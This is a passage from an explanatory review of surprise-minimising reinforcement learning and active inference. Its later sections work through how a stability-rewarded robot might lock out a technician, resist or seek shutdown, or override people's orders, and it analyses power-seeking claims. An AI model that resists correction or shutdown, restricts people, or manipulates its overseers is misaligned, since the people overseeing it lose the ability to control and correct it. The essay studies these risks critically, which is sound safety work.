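Berseth and colleagues proposed a measure of which environments suit their method. They trained one agent to minimise surprise and another to seek novelty, and compared the entropy of the states each one visited with the entropy for a random policy. In a stable environment, a random policy already has low entropy, so a surprise minimiser can't reduce it much, while a novelty seeker can increase it a lot. In an unstable environment, a random policy already has high entropy, so there is more room to reduce it than to increase it. The measure is the sum of the two differences, which is negative for unstable environments.

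| Environment | Novelty seeker minus random | SMiRL minus random | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Doom*, Defend the Line | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| *Doom*, Take Cover | −1.2 | −7.3 | −8.5 |
| *Assault* | 11.3 | −56.9 | −45.6 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1.9 | −10.2 | −8.3 |
| *Carnival* | 20.4 | −23.1 | −2.7 |
| *River Raid* | −5.5 | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| *Gravitar* | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
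| *Berzerk* | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

The last six are Atari games. Berseth and colleagues expected their method to do poorly on most Atari games because most lack a clear negative gap. In *River Raid*, the agent trained to reduce entropy ended up with more entropy than a random policy.

Designers have to train the agent before they can calculate the measure, so they can't use it to predict what the agent will do. The measure also doesn't distinguish control from hiding, since both reduce entropy. In *Assault*, for example, the agent hid on the left of the screen and was also good at shooting down ships.

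### Accepting surprise now for calm later

A surprise minimiser can accept more surprise in the short run to reduce it later. In a gridworld called HauntedHouse, enemies chase the agent from the start, but they can't enter a safe room on the far side of the map. The doors on the way are in different places in each episode, so searching for them is itself surprising. The best policy Berseth and colleagues found still searches for the doors, and its surprise is higher early in the episode but much lower once the agent reaches the safe room.

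SMiRL didn't find this policy by itself, because the agent never explored far enough to discover the safe room. It succeeded after the researchers added a bonus for visiting places it had rarely been. This bonus is compatible with a reward for predictability because it compares a place with everything the agent has met during training, while SMiRL compares a state only with the current episode. The agent can therefore try new things across its training to find a way of keeping each episode predictable. A novelty bonus also improved the humanoid's gait on the moving platform, but made no difference on the cliff or the pedestal, where the agent had already found a good policy.

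Reaching the safe room requires planning and persistence, but the agent uses the room to hide from the enemies and does nothing to them.

### The dark-room problem

In Tetris the agent sees the whole board, so it can't avoid a surprise by looking away. Most agents see only part of their surroundings. If the agent's model covers only what it observes, the agent isn't penalized for anything it can keep out of view, and an empty, unchanging room is an ideal place to stay. Researchers call this the dark-room problem.

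The problem is also an objection to the free-energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that living things act to minimise surprise in the long run, since people don't spend their lives in dark rooms. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) explains Friston's answer, which is that an organism has built-in expectations that come from the kind of creature it is. Given these expectations, being hungry in a dark room is a very surprising state for an animal. An agent that builds its model from scratch in each episode has no such expectations.

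Designers can load chosen experiences into the agent's memory before it starts. Berseth and colleagues did this with Tetris boards, and the agent stacked its pieces to match them, in one case as a box and in another as a checkerboard. When they added the SMiRL reward to a reward for walking and loaded eight recordings of walking into the memory, the humanoid learned faster and fell less. Loading the memory this way might make a dark room unattractive, but the reward then depends partly on what the designer wants the agent to experience.

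Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, define a dark room as a state whose observations have the lowest entropy available. If the agent could always tell from an observation which state it was in, the entropy of its observations *o* splits into two parts:

H(o) = E[H(o | s)] + H(s).

The first part is how unpredictable each state looks, averaged over the states the agent visits, and the second is visitation entropy, which measures how evenly the agent spreads its time across states. Suppose one room always looks the same and another has three lights that each go on or off at random, which gives 3 bits of entropy. An agent that stays in the quiet room has an entropy of 0, so a surprise minimiser stays there. An agent that divides its time equally between the rooms has ½ × 3 + 1 = 2.5 bits. The maximum is about 3.17 bits, which an agent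 that seeks surprise reaches by spending eight-ninths of its time in the room with the lights.

A switch that stopped the lights would make the second room just as quiet as the first. In Fickinger and colleagues' gridworlds, where the agent sees only a window of five cells by five, agents trained with SMiRL turned to face the wall or stayed in empty rooms. In a similar gridworld with a switch that stopped the lights changing colour, they learned to press it, while agents rewarded for novelty did not. The same reward led to hiding in one test and to control in another. (The plots show the best three of six runs for each method, so they indicate what a method can achieve and not what it usually does.)

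### Rewarding steady beliefs

Rhinehart and colleagues tried to make hiding less attractive by computing the reward from the agent's beliefs instead of its observations. In their example, an agent is chopping down a tree when a goat wanders out of view. If the reward depended only on observations, the agent could ignore the goat. But an agent that keeps track of where the goat might be becomes less and less certain, and it can stop this by finding the goat and building a fence around it.

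Their agent learns a model that turns a series of partial images into a belief *q*, a probability distribution over hidden states of the world. It also keeps *q̄*, the average of its beliefs over the episode so far. The researchers compared several rewards built from these. *Certainty* is high when the agent is sure of the current state. *Information gain* is high when an observation provides a lot of information that was not in the model's forecast *p*. *Niche creation* applies SMiRL's reward to beliefs, and is high when the agent is certain of a state that has been typical of the episode. Their main reward, called IC2 (intrinsic control via information capture), is high when the current belief matches the average belief, even if both are uncertain.

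To see which behaviour each reward favours, suppose a ball jumps at random among four cells on every step. The agent can hide where it never sees the ball, watch the ball, or stop it for good. In the long run, it earns the following rewards per step, in bits.

| Reward | Formula (averaged over *q*) | Hide | Watch | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | log q | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Information gain | log q − log p | 0 | 2 | 0 |
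| Niche creation | log q̄ | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| IC2 | log q̄ − log q | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Niche creation + information gain | log q̄ + log q − log p | −2 | 0 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for information gain should watch the ball and leave it moving. A reward for certainty makes watching the ball and stopping it equally good. Of the rewards in the table, only niche creation makes stopping the ball strictly best.

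One weakness of IC2 is that an agent whose belief never changes gets the highest possible reward, even if that belief is complete ignorance. An agent that hides from the ball can therefore score as well as one that stops it. But this tie breaks if the agent sees the ball and then walks away, because its belief starts out precise and spreads over the four cells, and it loses reward while the belief is changing. Rhinehart and colleagues included the term that tolerates uncertainty to encourage the agent to explore and perhaps find a broader niche.

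None of these rewards can make an agent control something its model doesn't represent. The researchers therefore trained a second policy to explore, rewarding it for reaching states where seven versions of the model made different predictions. They used its experience only to improve the model.

### Hiding, watching and stopping in practice

Rhinehart and colleagues tested the rewards in three environments. In the first, moving particles occupy one of two rooms, and the agent can stop a particle permanently by "tagging" it. The small version has two particles in a five-by-five grid, and the agent sees a three-by-three area. The large version has five particles in a 15-by-15 grid, and the agent sees a five-by-five area. The second environment is a three-dimensional room with a bouncing box, which the agent can freeze or pin against a wall. The third is a *Doom* arena where the agent can turn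 and shoot at approaching monsters. They trained three agents with each reward for five million steps and tested each agent in 50 episodes. They measured how often the moving things were in view and how often the agent controlled them.

| Reward | Particles stopped (small) | Particles stopped (large) | Time box held | Monsters killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC2 | 95% | 58% | 73% | 28.2 |
| Niche creation + information gain | 92% | 67% | 84% | 0 |
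| Niche creation | 50% | 0% | 39% | 10.0 |
| Certainty | 6% | 0% | 29% | 7.2 |
| Information gain | 0% | 26% | 57% | 0.2 |
| SMiRL, on observations | 25% | 11% | 46% | 7.6 |
| Random actions | 61% | 27% | 54% | 14.2 |
| Policy with privileged information | 98% | 89% | 95% | 28.0 |

The IC2 agents looked for moving things and stopped them. In the *Doom* arena, they turned steadily in one direction and shot what they found. They did as well as an agent trained on the true game score.

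The random policy is the most useful comparison for SMiRL because acting at random stops many particles by accident, at least in a small room. The SMiRL agents controlled less than the random policy in every column, so they had learned to keep away from the moving particles rather than merely failing to learn control.

The information-gain agents did what the calculation suggests. In the small two-room world, they had the particles in view 55% of the time and stopped none of them. In the *Doom* arena they turned until a monster was close and then kept it in the centre of the view. (An empowerment agent, which the researchers included as a baseline, also stopped no particles in either version.)

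Combining niche creation with information gain rewards an agent as much for watching a moving object as for stopping it, so the agents' behaviour varied between environments. They stopped nearly all the particles in the small grid, but mostly watched the monsters and killed none. They tended to trap the box against a wall and let it bounce back and forth, although they could have frozen it. Rhinehart and colleagues suggest that the box's continued movement gave the agents more information to gain.

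Two results don't fit the calculation. Agents rewarded for certainty should have watched the particles in the small grid, but they had them in view only 1% of the time. Agents rewarded for niche creation should have stopped the particles, but in the large grid they never saw one. This is probably because the calculation assumes a perfect model. If a learned model loses track of unseen particles and its uncertainty about them doesn't rise as much as it should, the agent loses very little reward by hiding. Exploration probably matters too. Rhinehart and colleagues think IC2 did better than niche creation in the *Doom* arena because its tolerance of uncertainty led the agent to look around more.

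Each reward had only three training runs, so small differences in the table mean little. But the gap between 95% and 25% is large, and the same contrast appears in every environment. The researchers warn that such an agent might learn to disable other robots, or to trap or destroy living things.

### When control is worth the trouble

These experiments suggest when an agent will control its surroundings, and a simple calculation makes the conditions clearer. Suppose a rolling ball adds 2 bits of surprise on every step that the robot stands still. Catching the ball takes five steps at 3 bits each, because the chase is more surprising than standing still, and after that there is no surprise. Catching the ball therefore adds 15 bits in total, which is less than the robot would get from standing still in any episode of eight steps or more.

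If there is also a quiet corridor two steps away, a robot whose reward depends on what it observes will hide there, because it loses only 4 bits by going there. If the reward instead depends on the robot's beliefs about the ball, as in niche creation, the robot still loses 2 bits per step in the corridor. It should then catch the ball, as long as its model keeps track of balls it can't see.

The stability of the world matters just as much. If the ball hardly ever moves and adds only 0.1 bits of surprise per step, catching it lowers total surprise only if the episode lasts more than 150 steps. In shorter episodes, the robot might as well stand still. The robot also has to discover that catching the ball eventually lowers its surprise. Its first attempts during training will only raise it, and if the robot gives up too early it will go to the corridor instead, much as the agent in HauntedHouse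 failed to find the safe room.

So whether rewarding predictability leads to control or hiding depends on the circumstances. The agent controls its surroundings when it can't escape the disturbance by looking away, the disturbance lasts long enough, and the agent has explored enough to learn how to stop it. Many simple games lack these conditions, but a capable robot with a good memory, working for months in a busy building, would meet most of them.

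### An agent that locks itself in

Later researchers have mostly tried to solve the dark-room problem, and their experiments further test these conditions. Fickinger and colleagues gave one agent two policies that take turns acting. The Explore policy earns reward when the Control policy is surprised, and Control earns reward for avoiding surprise. Explore is meant to keep moving the agent out of its dark room, so that Control has to learn to deal with the world. The researchers proved that if there is a dark room within a fixed number of steps of every state, this contest makes the agent come within that number of steps of every state.

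In one gridworld, the agent started in a room that changed at random, with an open door to a dark room. The Control policy first learned to go through the door. The Explore policy then learned to go back and stand as far from the door as possible, so that Control would run out of time. In response, Control learned to enter the dark room and lock the door behind it.

This behavior is hard to classify as either hiding or controlling. The agent still avoids the noise, but it now changes its environment so that nothing can bring the noise back. In this experiment, it was shutting out only the other policy that controlled the same body. The experiment shows that an agent that hides from noise can start to control objects when something keeps bringing the noise back.

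How often the model is reset also made a difference. When Fickinger and colleagues reset it after each round, instead of only at the end of an episode, their agents used the switch that stopped the lights more often than the SMiRL agents did. They argue that a model with such a short memory gives no reward for returning to familiar places, so the agent has a stronger reason to quieten the place it is in.

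### Butterflies and mazes

Simply adding a reward for raising surprise to a reward for lowering it, in fixed proportions, leaves a weaker version of one or the other, because the two rewards are the same quantity with opposite signs. *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points this out and instead trains a mixture of policies within a single network, some to maximise surprise and some to minimise it.

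*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) uses two small worlds to show when minimising surprise works and when maximising it does. In one, butterflies move about at random and the agent can catch them. In the other, the agent is in a maze where nothing else moves. The agents see the whole map in both. The surprise minimiser caught the butterflies, because each catch removed a source of change, but it stood still in the maze. The surprise maximiser found its way through the maze but avoided the butterflies. The results are averages over five runs.

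This closely fits the earlier pattern. The agent that could see everything couldn't hide, so it controlled what moved and did nothing where nothing moved. Hugessen and colleagues also found that agents learned Tetris better when rewarded for minimising surprise than when rewarded for clearing rows.

Their own method chooses whether to maximise or minimise surprise in each episode. It compares the entropy at the end of an episode with the entropy under a random policy, and tends to choose the objective that has produced the larger difference in either direction. On a large map with very few butterflies, a random policy catches hardly any, so the method chose to minimise surprise and the agent caught nearly all of them. On a crowded map, a random policy catches many by accident, so the agent learned to avoid them because that made a bigger difference. Rewarding an agent for its effect on surprise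 can therefore lead it either to stop things moving or to leave them moving.

The evidence from Atari games is less consistent. Fickinger and colleagues found that SMiRL agents mostly scored poorly because they hid from enemies. The agents did best in *Freeway*, a game about crossing a busy road, where low entropy correlates with not being hit. Hugessen and colleagues found that their surprise minimiser scored zero in *Freeway*, which is also the score for never crossing the road. The two groups used different learning algorithms and processed the images differently, and either difference might explain the disagreement. The disagreement shows that the name of a reward doesn't reliably predict what a trained agent will do.

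Furutanpey and Dustdar proposed a single reward in July 2026 that is meant to produce both kinds of behaviour without switching. It is

I(θ; S′) − λ E[H(S′ | θ)],

where S′ is the next state, θ stands for the unknown rules of the environment, and λ is a weight. The first term is how much the agent expects to learn about the rules, and the second is the randomness that would remain if it knew them. Suppose the agent is equally unsure whether a lever turns a lamp on or off, and the lever always does the same thing. Trying the lever for the first time earns 1 bit, and after that it earns nothing. A lamp that the agent knows to flicker at random, with a fifty-fifty chance each time, has nothing to teach it and costs λ per step.

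An agent with this reward should explore at first and then avoid noise. This stops the agent from standing still in the maze, at least until it has learned the maze. Once there is nothing left to learn, the agent can avoid noise either by leaving it or by stopping it, and the formula doesn't favour either. Its choice would again depend on the layout of the environment.

### Resetting the need instead of meeting it

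An agent may also be able to alter the quantity its reward measures. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) studied a homeostatic reward, which is related to surprise minimisation. Under this reward, an agent has internal needs that grow over time, and it earns reward for relieving them. The agent was placed in a gridworld where it had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and it had needs to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Metoyer also gave some agents an action that set all their needs to zero.

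Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without that action and in 2 of 80 with it. In a second gridworld, the figures were 20 of 20 without it and 0 of 20 with it.

The reward doesn't explain this failure. Each of the three needs starts at 0.5, and the agent's total drive is the sum of their squares, 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The reward at each step is the fall in drive, so the agent can't earn more than 0.75 from its needs in an episode, however often it resets them. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each gridworld and found that solving the task could always earn more than this. The best policy uses the reset once or twice and then goes to the goal.

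The trained agents didn't find that policy, and their actions stayed close to random. This is probably because an agent acting at random presses the reset often enough to keep its needs low, so useful actions bring little relief for it to learn from. With a penalty of 0.1 for each reset, the agents learned the first task in every run. Predicting behaviour from a reward's best policy alone, as the calculations above do, can therefore mislead, because an agent may never get near that policy.

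### Making office workers more predictable

Only one of these experiments had people as the source of surprise, and they were simulated. In *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to set hourly energy prices for an office building. They rewarded it mainly for lowering the energy bill and added a SMiRL reward for seeing familiar patterns of consumption. To earn the added reward, the agent had to get the workers to use energy in much the same way every day.

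With a weight of 0.12 on the SMiRL reward, energy use was steadier from day to day, and the agent reached its best prices after about 50,000 steps, compared with about 110,000 without the SMiRL reward. A weight of 0.25 or more gave worse results than no SMiRL reward. The agent moved the workers' consumption out of the expensive hours and into a sharp peak just before them, which Arnold and colleagues admit would be bad for the grid if many buildings did the same.

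This agent could not hide from its surroundings, because it saw the workers' consumption every day. It could change only prices, so it could reduce its surprise only by influencing what the workers did. That is a mild form of power over people, and the designers gave it to the agent deliberately. The simulated workers only responded to prices and could not object to the agent or switch it off.

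## Would an agent rewarded for stability resist people and shutdown?

Unlike the simulated office workers, real people interfere with machines all the time, by moving things, adjusting settings and pulling plugs. The argument that an agent with a reward for stability would resist this interference has three premises:

1. People make the agent's surroundings less predictable.
2. The agent can make its surroundings more predictable by restricting people, and this costs it less than tolerating them or finding some other solution.
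3. A correction changes the agent's surroundings or its behaviour, so the agent has the same reason to prevent a correction as to prevent any other disturbance.

If all three are true, the agent has a reason to gain power over people, and in particular to stop them from correcting it. The agent need not be hostile to people or want to survive, because a technician affects its reward much as a rolling ball does.

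The first premise is only partly true. Arnold and colleagues expected a reward for low surprise to speed up learning because people behave predictably in aggregate. An agent with a good model can predict many individuals too. If it has learned a technician's timetable, for example, the technician's visits will cause it little surprise. But people also respond to what the agent does, and someone who finds a door locked for the first time may well do something the agent didn't predict.

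Rhinehart and colleagues accept much of this argument. They warn that such agents might disable other robots, or trap or destroy living things, because doing so would end an agent's uncertainty about them. They make an exception for an agent that estimates it could avoid more uncertainty by cooperating. Their experiments did not test these predictions, since none included other robots or living things.

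### A technician and a valve

Suppose a robot runs a pump room for 100 steps, and on every step a technician next door sets a valve to open or closed at random. The robot can't see the valve, so it gives each setting a probability of ½ and loses 1 bit of reward per step. If it locked the technician out and left the valve in one position, it would lose 6 bits of reward once and nothing after that. Locking the door would break even after six steps and save 94 bits over the whole episode.

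Suppose the technician alternates, opening the valve on one step and closing it on the next. A robot that has learned the pattern always knows the setting. If it is rewarded for certainty, it loses nothing and has no reason to give up 6 bits for a lock. If it is rewarded for low state-visitation entropy, it still loses about 1 bit per step, because the valve spends half its time in each position and the order doesn't affect this entropy. It should therefore lock the technician out, even though it can predict every move.

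Rhinehart and colleagues draw the same contrast. They expect an agent that minimises uncertainty about the present state to accept predictable changes, but expect one that minimises visitation entropy to try to prevent all change. They preferred the second objective because they suspect that agents skilled at preventing change will generally learn more complex behaviour. This tendency to prevent change also makes the third premise true.

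Most corrections are single changes. Suppose the technician leaves the valve open for 50 steps and then, after giving notice, closes it for good. The valve again spends half the episode in each position. Under the niche-creation reward, which applies SMiRL's idea to the agent's beliefs, the robot loses exactly as much as when the technician alternates. The total is the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to arrange 50 open steps and 50 closed ones, or about 96 bits. The table shows what the robot loses over 100 steps if it leaves the door unlocked.

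| What the technician does | Certainty | Niche creation | IC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the valve alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sets it at random on every step | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Alternates predictably | 0 | 96 | 96 |
| Changes it once, halfway, with notice | 0 | 96 | 96 |

The IC2 column may look odd, but IC2 rewards unchanging beliefs, even unchanging ignorance. An IC2 robot would tolerate a random technician whose work it never sees, and lock out a predictable one. (If it could see the valve, the random technician would cost it about as much as the predictable one.)

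Giving the robot notice of a correction therefore removes its reason to resist only under the certainty reward. Under niche creation, the robot loses 6.6 bits even from a change that lasts only for the final step, slightly more than it loses from the lock. The robot also has reason to resist only if it thinks a correction is reasonably likely. If it puts the chance of the halfway change below about 6%, it expects to lose more bits from the lock than the lock would save.

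*Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (2023) aims to make robots easier for people to predict. It uses another measure of predictability, the *entropy rate*, which is the long-run average entropy per step of an agent's trajectory. An alternating valve has a visitation entropy of 1 bit but an entropy rate of zero, because each setting determines the next. A designer who wants steady behaviour without resistance to planned changes has good reason to choose the entropy rate over visitation entropy.

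The second premise depends on how much surprise the lock causes the robot in total. That total is six bits only if the technician gives up. If the technician tries a new way in on every step, the robot may face more surprise than it did before.

We can also quantify the exception for cooperation. Suppose the technician maintains the pump, which would otherwise fail at random and worsen the robot's score by 3 bits per step. Locking the door improves the score by only 1 bit per step and prevents maintenance, so the robot should leave it open. But the robot would do better still by admitting the technician only for repairs, which is also a form of power over people. The exception no longer applies once the robot can repair the pump itself.

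### When switching off is the best outcome

An agent whose rewards are never positive may also get the most reward by switching itself off, if being off counts as zero. If the agent keeps doing this, its designer might add a constant bonus for every step it stays on.

With a discount factor of 0.9, an endless stream of 1 bit per step is worth 10 bits. The three options are then worth the following for the robot whose technician sets the valve at random.

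| Bonus per step | Leave the technician alone | Lock the technician out | Switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −6 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 14 | 0 |

With no bonus, the robot does best to switch itself off. Once the bonus exceeds 0.6, it does best to stay on and lock the technician out. The robot gets the bonus whether it locks the door or leaves it open, so the bonus doesn't affect that choice. But a large enough bonus makes staying on better than switching off, and a robot that stays on does better with the door locked. The bonus also gives the robot a reason to resist anyone who tries to switch it off.

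*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a general version of this result for AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that can learn any computable environment. The paper defines death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations or rewards, and shows that AIXI treats death exactly like a permanent state with a reward of zero. An agent that knows its environment therefore avoids actions that lead to certain death if its rewards are never negative, and seeks them if its rewards are always negative. Adding a constant to every reward normally leaves an agent's choices unchanged, but here it can change whether the agent avoids or seeks death, because the reward for being dead stays at zero.

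Surprise-minimising rewards are especially sensitive to this because their sign can depend on the units of measurement, as it can with the bell-curve reward that Berseth and colleagues used for the humanoid. Suppose a joint angle varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 radians. Its average contribution to the reward is then −ln 0.1 − ½, or about +1.8 per step. In degrees, the same standard deviation is 5.7, and the contribution is about −2.2. If this joint supplied the whole reward, measuring it in degrees instead of radians would give the agent a reason to stop rather than stay on.

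Berseth and colleagues' changes to Tetris come close to testing this reasoning, although their agents had no off switch. Losing on purpose benefited the agent when a loss ended the episode, but not when it only emptied the board and left the agent's memory intact, because the loss was then just another disturbance. This suggests that an agent might accept a permanent shutdown but resist a temporary one if it would keep its memory and wake to find that people had changed its environment.

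### Why a bonus can't make shutdown safe

A designer can't choose a fixed bonus that keeps the robot indifferent between staying on and switching off as the amount of surprise changes. If the robot can't lock the door and the technician causes 1 bit of surprise per step, a bonus of 1 makes it indifferent. But if the technician goes on holiday, the robot gains 1 per step by staying on and should resist shutdown. If a second technician doubles the surprise, it should switch itself off. The robot also loses most from shutdown when its surroundings are calmest, and they may be calm because it has already brought them under control.

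An agent that wants to be off isn't safe either. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the philosopher Elliott Thornley's standard, which is that an agent should shut down when someone presses the shutdown button and should try neither to prevent nor to cause the press. A robot with only negative rewards wouldn't prevent the press, but it would have a reason to cause it, for example by misbehaving until someone presses the button. The paper drops the ban on causing shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps should encourage people to stop it. The robot has a much worse reason for causing shutdown, since it wants to be off whenever its work is unpredictable.

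Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this by building agents that prefer death, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself further. They admit that such an agent would pose its own risk, and that giving it a fairly safe way to destroy itself would be a significant challenge.

They also prove that an AIXI agent becomes more confident that its surroundings are safe each time it survives a risk, because it can never observe its own death. Such an agent might underestimate the chance that people will switch it off, and so take fewer precautions than the table implies.

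*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), which also models shutdown as a permanent state with zero reward, gives a more general reason to doubt that adjusting one reward will be enough. It proves that no single reward can meet all five standard criteria for *corrigibility* (roughly, that an agent accepts correction) in every environment of a broad class. It proposes instead keeping several separate rewards in strict order of priority, with the safety rewards ahead of the task reward. A reward for stability could then decide only between actions that the safety rewards rank equally. This would fix the valve example, provided that the designers had thought to make the safety rewards penalize locking people out.

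### Active inference and preferred futures

So far the agent's own past has determined which states count as normal. *Active inference*, an approach to building agents that comes out of Friston's free-energy principle, also describes behaviour as reducing surprise, but it gives the agent preferences about what should happen. The agent compares plans by their *expected free energy*, and favours plans for which it is low. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, define it as

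G(u) = risk + ambiguity − novelty,

where *u* is a plan. *Risk* measures how far the states that the agent expects under the plan depart from a preferred distribution. It is the average of log q(x | u) − log p̂(x), where *q* is the agent's forecast of future states *x* and *p̂* is the preferred distribution. *Ambiguity* is how unpredictable the agent's observations would be even if it knew the states. *Novelty* is how much the observations would teach the agent about the unknown parameters of its model, and it counts in a plan's favour.

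Suppose the robot has a reliable gauge for the valve's setting and already understands how everything works, so ambiguity and novelty are both zero. Only risk remains, and it depends on how strongly the robot prefers the valve to be open. The table gives the risk per step, in bits.

| Preferred probability of "open" | Technician sets the valve at random | Robot locks the valve open |
|---|---|---|
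| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| 0.999 | 3.98 | 0.001 |

If the robot prefers the valve to be open half the time, it should leave the technician alone, because a locked valve would depart from that preference. With a preference of 0.9, a lock offsets its 6-bit penalty in eleven steps, and with 0.999 it does so in two. *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (2026) points out that the preferred distribution also sets the weight of satisfying preferences relative to gaining information. Sharpening the preferences to make an agent pursue its task harder therefore also increases what the agent gains by keeping people out.

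An agent may also have no preference about a variable. In *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022), this means the agent likes whatever it predicts will happen, so the variable adds no risk. A robot with no preference about the valve would have no direct reason to control it. It might still have an ordinary instrumental reason if the valve affected a water level it did have preferences about, but that reason wouldn't come from a preference for stability.

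This differs greatly from SMiRL. Active inference methods typically encode the task in a preferred distribution chosen in advance, while SMiRL builds its distribution from the states the agent has visited, as Berseth and colleagues observe. Expected free energy is therefore only partly an intrinsic objective. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020) divides it into an "extrinsic value", which depends on preferred observations, and an "epistemic value", which depends on what the agent learns. IC2 falls between SMiRL and expected free energy. Its formula is the risk term with the sign reversed and the agent's average belief in place of the preferred distribution, so an IC2 robot can score well even when a valve varies at random.

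A preference for obeying shutdown requests works only if it outweighs everything else that the agent expects to lose by shutting down. Suppose the preferred distribution gives a probability of 0.99 to the robot being off after a request. Staying on then carries a penalty of log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. But the robot's preferences about the world still count while it is off. If the distribution gives a probability of 0.999 to a valve being open, and the robot expects the technician to set the valve at random for 100 steps after it shuts down, obeying carries a penalty of 398 bits, so the robot should resist.

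Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*. They argue that minimising expected free energy makes agents cautious, because the risk term steers them away from outcomes that have low probability under their preferences. They add that such an agent would be curious about people and might ask questions before acting. But this caution concerns the agent's own preferences, and the robot that locks the door after two steps is cautious in the same sense.

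They therefore propose that agents should learn people's world models, including their preferences, and act to satisfy those preferences. They define a person's well-being as the log probability of that person's experience under the person's own world model, and harm as the negative of this, which is the person's surprise. An agent that prefers low harm might learn to obey orders, because disobedience surprises people. It might also learn to protect itself so that it can keep preventing harm. Self-preservation would then be a means of helping people, and the agent would give it up if protecting itself harmed them.

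Da Costa and colleagues concede that understanding people doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since an agent could use that understanding to deceive or manipulate them. Even a benevolent agent might override an explicit order if it calculated that doing so would leave the person better off. They suggest limiting what such agents can do until the agents understand people well enough. Another problem is that preferences in this framework can change with experience. Someone used to a confined and uneventful life would rarely be surprised, and so would count as well off.

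### Is minimising free energy the same as seeking power?

Some writers make the stronger claim that free energy explains power-seeking in general. In the online essay *The two conceptions of Active Inference*, Roman Leventov separates active inference as a design for AI systems from active inference as a theory of what agents are. He holds that the theory "exactly equals instrumental convergence", but acknowledges that the theory in its most general form leaves open where an agent's preferences come from.

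This second point makes the first hard to accept. Instrumental convergence is supposed to hold across many different preferences, but an agent can't use expected free energy to choose an action until its preferences are specified. In the valve example, minimizing expected free energy could mean locking the valve open, locking it closed or leaving the technician alone, depending on those preferences. To establish instrumental convergence, we would have to show that most preferred distributions lead to the same means. Turner and colleagues proved a result of this kind for reward functions, but calling the goal "low free energy" doesn't prove one for expected free energy.

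The theory is also too general to predict that some agents will seek power and others won't. It says that a system's most likely behaviour maximises the evidence for a model of the world in which that behaviour is likely, which Da Costa and colleagues themselves call a tautology. If every agent minimises free energy under some model, so does an agent that shuts down on request.

Jonas Hallgren makes a more specific claim in *Power-Seeking = Minimising free energy*, that seeking power is the same as minimising free energy. In his example, Alice and Bob are playing chess. Alice controls her own moves, but Bob's are a source of uncertainty. If she could read Bob's mind, she could predict every future position, which Hallgren describes as the upper limit of power. Alice seeks power by reducing the influence of Bob's moves, and Hallgren equates this with minimising the free energy of her environment.

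The weak step in the argument is going from predicting Bob to controlling the game. If Bob has a forced checkmate in three moves, Alice can predict his every move and still lose. In the simpler case of the alternating technician, the robot predicts the valve setting without error but has no influence over it, because its actions carry no information about the setting. Prediction isn't the same thing as power, though it often helps an agent gain power. In most positions, Alice would play much better if she knew Bob's replies.

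The earlier corridor example counts against Hallgren's further claim that power-seeking doesn't arise when an agent faces no uncertainty about its environment. Nothing in the corridor happened by chance, yet the room with two resting places still had more POWER, because it was uncertain which goal the agent would have.

A commenter objected that keeping an environment orderly takes energy, which limits how much of it an agent can control. The commenter also argued that honesty and cooperation usually serve intelligent agents better than deception when they deal with each other repeatedly and can all gain. Hallgren answered that a far-sighted AI would see the universe as a fixed stock of resources and would cooperate only until people could no longer stop it. This may be right about some agents, but it assumes that the agent seeks ever more resources, which a robot whose goal is to keep a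 pump room quiet may not do.

Later attempts to connect the two ideas rely on more than surprise minimisation. Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, reports that active inference accounts for goals such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. But his version combines empowerment with curiosity, which he defines as a reward for prediction errors, nearly the opposite of a reward for stability. His evidence is a table that assigns each goal to curiosity, empowerment or both, and no experiment supports it. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, also derive power-seeking from an empowerment term, for agents related to AIXI. It isn't surprising that an agent rewarded directly for influence seeks it.

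### Agents that only seem to like stability

*It's Easy to Overestimate The Degree to which Agents Minimize Prediction Error*, an online essay, points out that almost any agent that has learned its environment well will look as if it seeks predictability. It repeats the actions that have worked and keeps returning to the states it prefers. Seeing an agent keep its surroundings steady and turn people away therefore wouldn't show that it values stability. The essay's example is a person who claims to like variety but often eats the same meals. An observer might conclude that the person likes familiarity, when the person likes those particular meals.

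A commenter replied that surprise might be bad in itself, and that people enjoy it only when another part of the mind expects it and sends a positive signal. This could be true of people, but it makes the theory very hard to test, because people who like routine and people who like variety would both count as evidence for it.

An experimenter could tell the two explanations apart only by making predictability conflict with the agent's other goals. Suppose a robot's task is to pump as much water as possible, and a technician's unpredictable adjustments increase the flow. A robot that cares only about water should let the technician in, while one with a strong enough reward for stability should lock the door and accept a lower flow. If the adjustments reduced the flow instead, both robots would have a reason to lock the door, so the experimenter would learn very little from seeing them do it.

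## Do agents told to leave the world unchanged block other people's changes?

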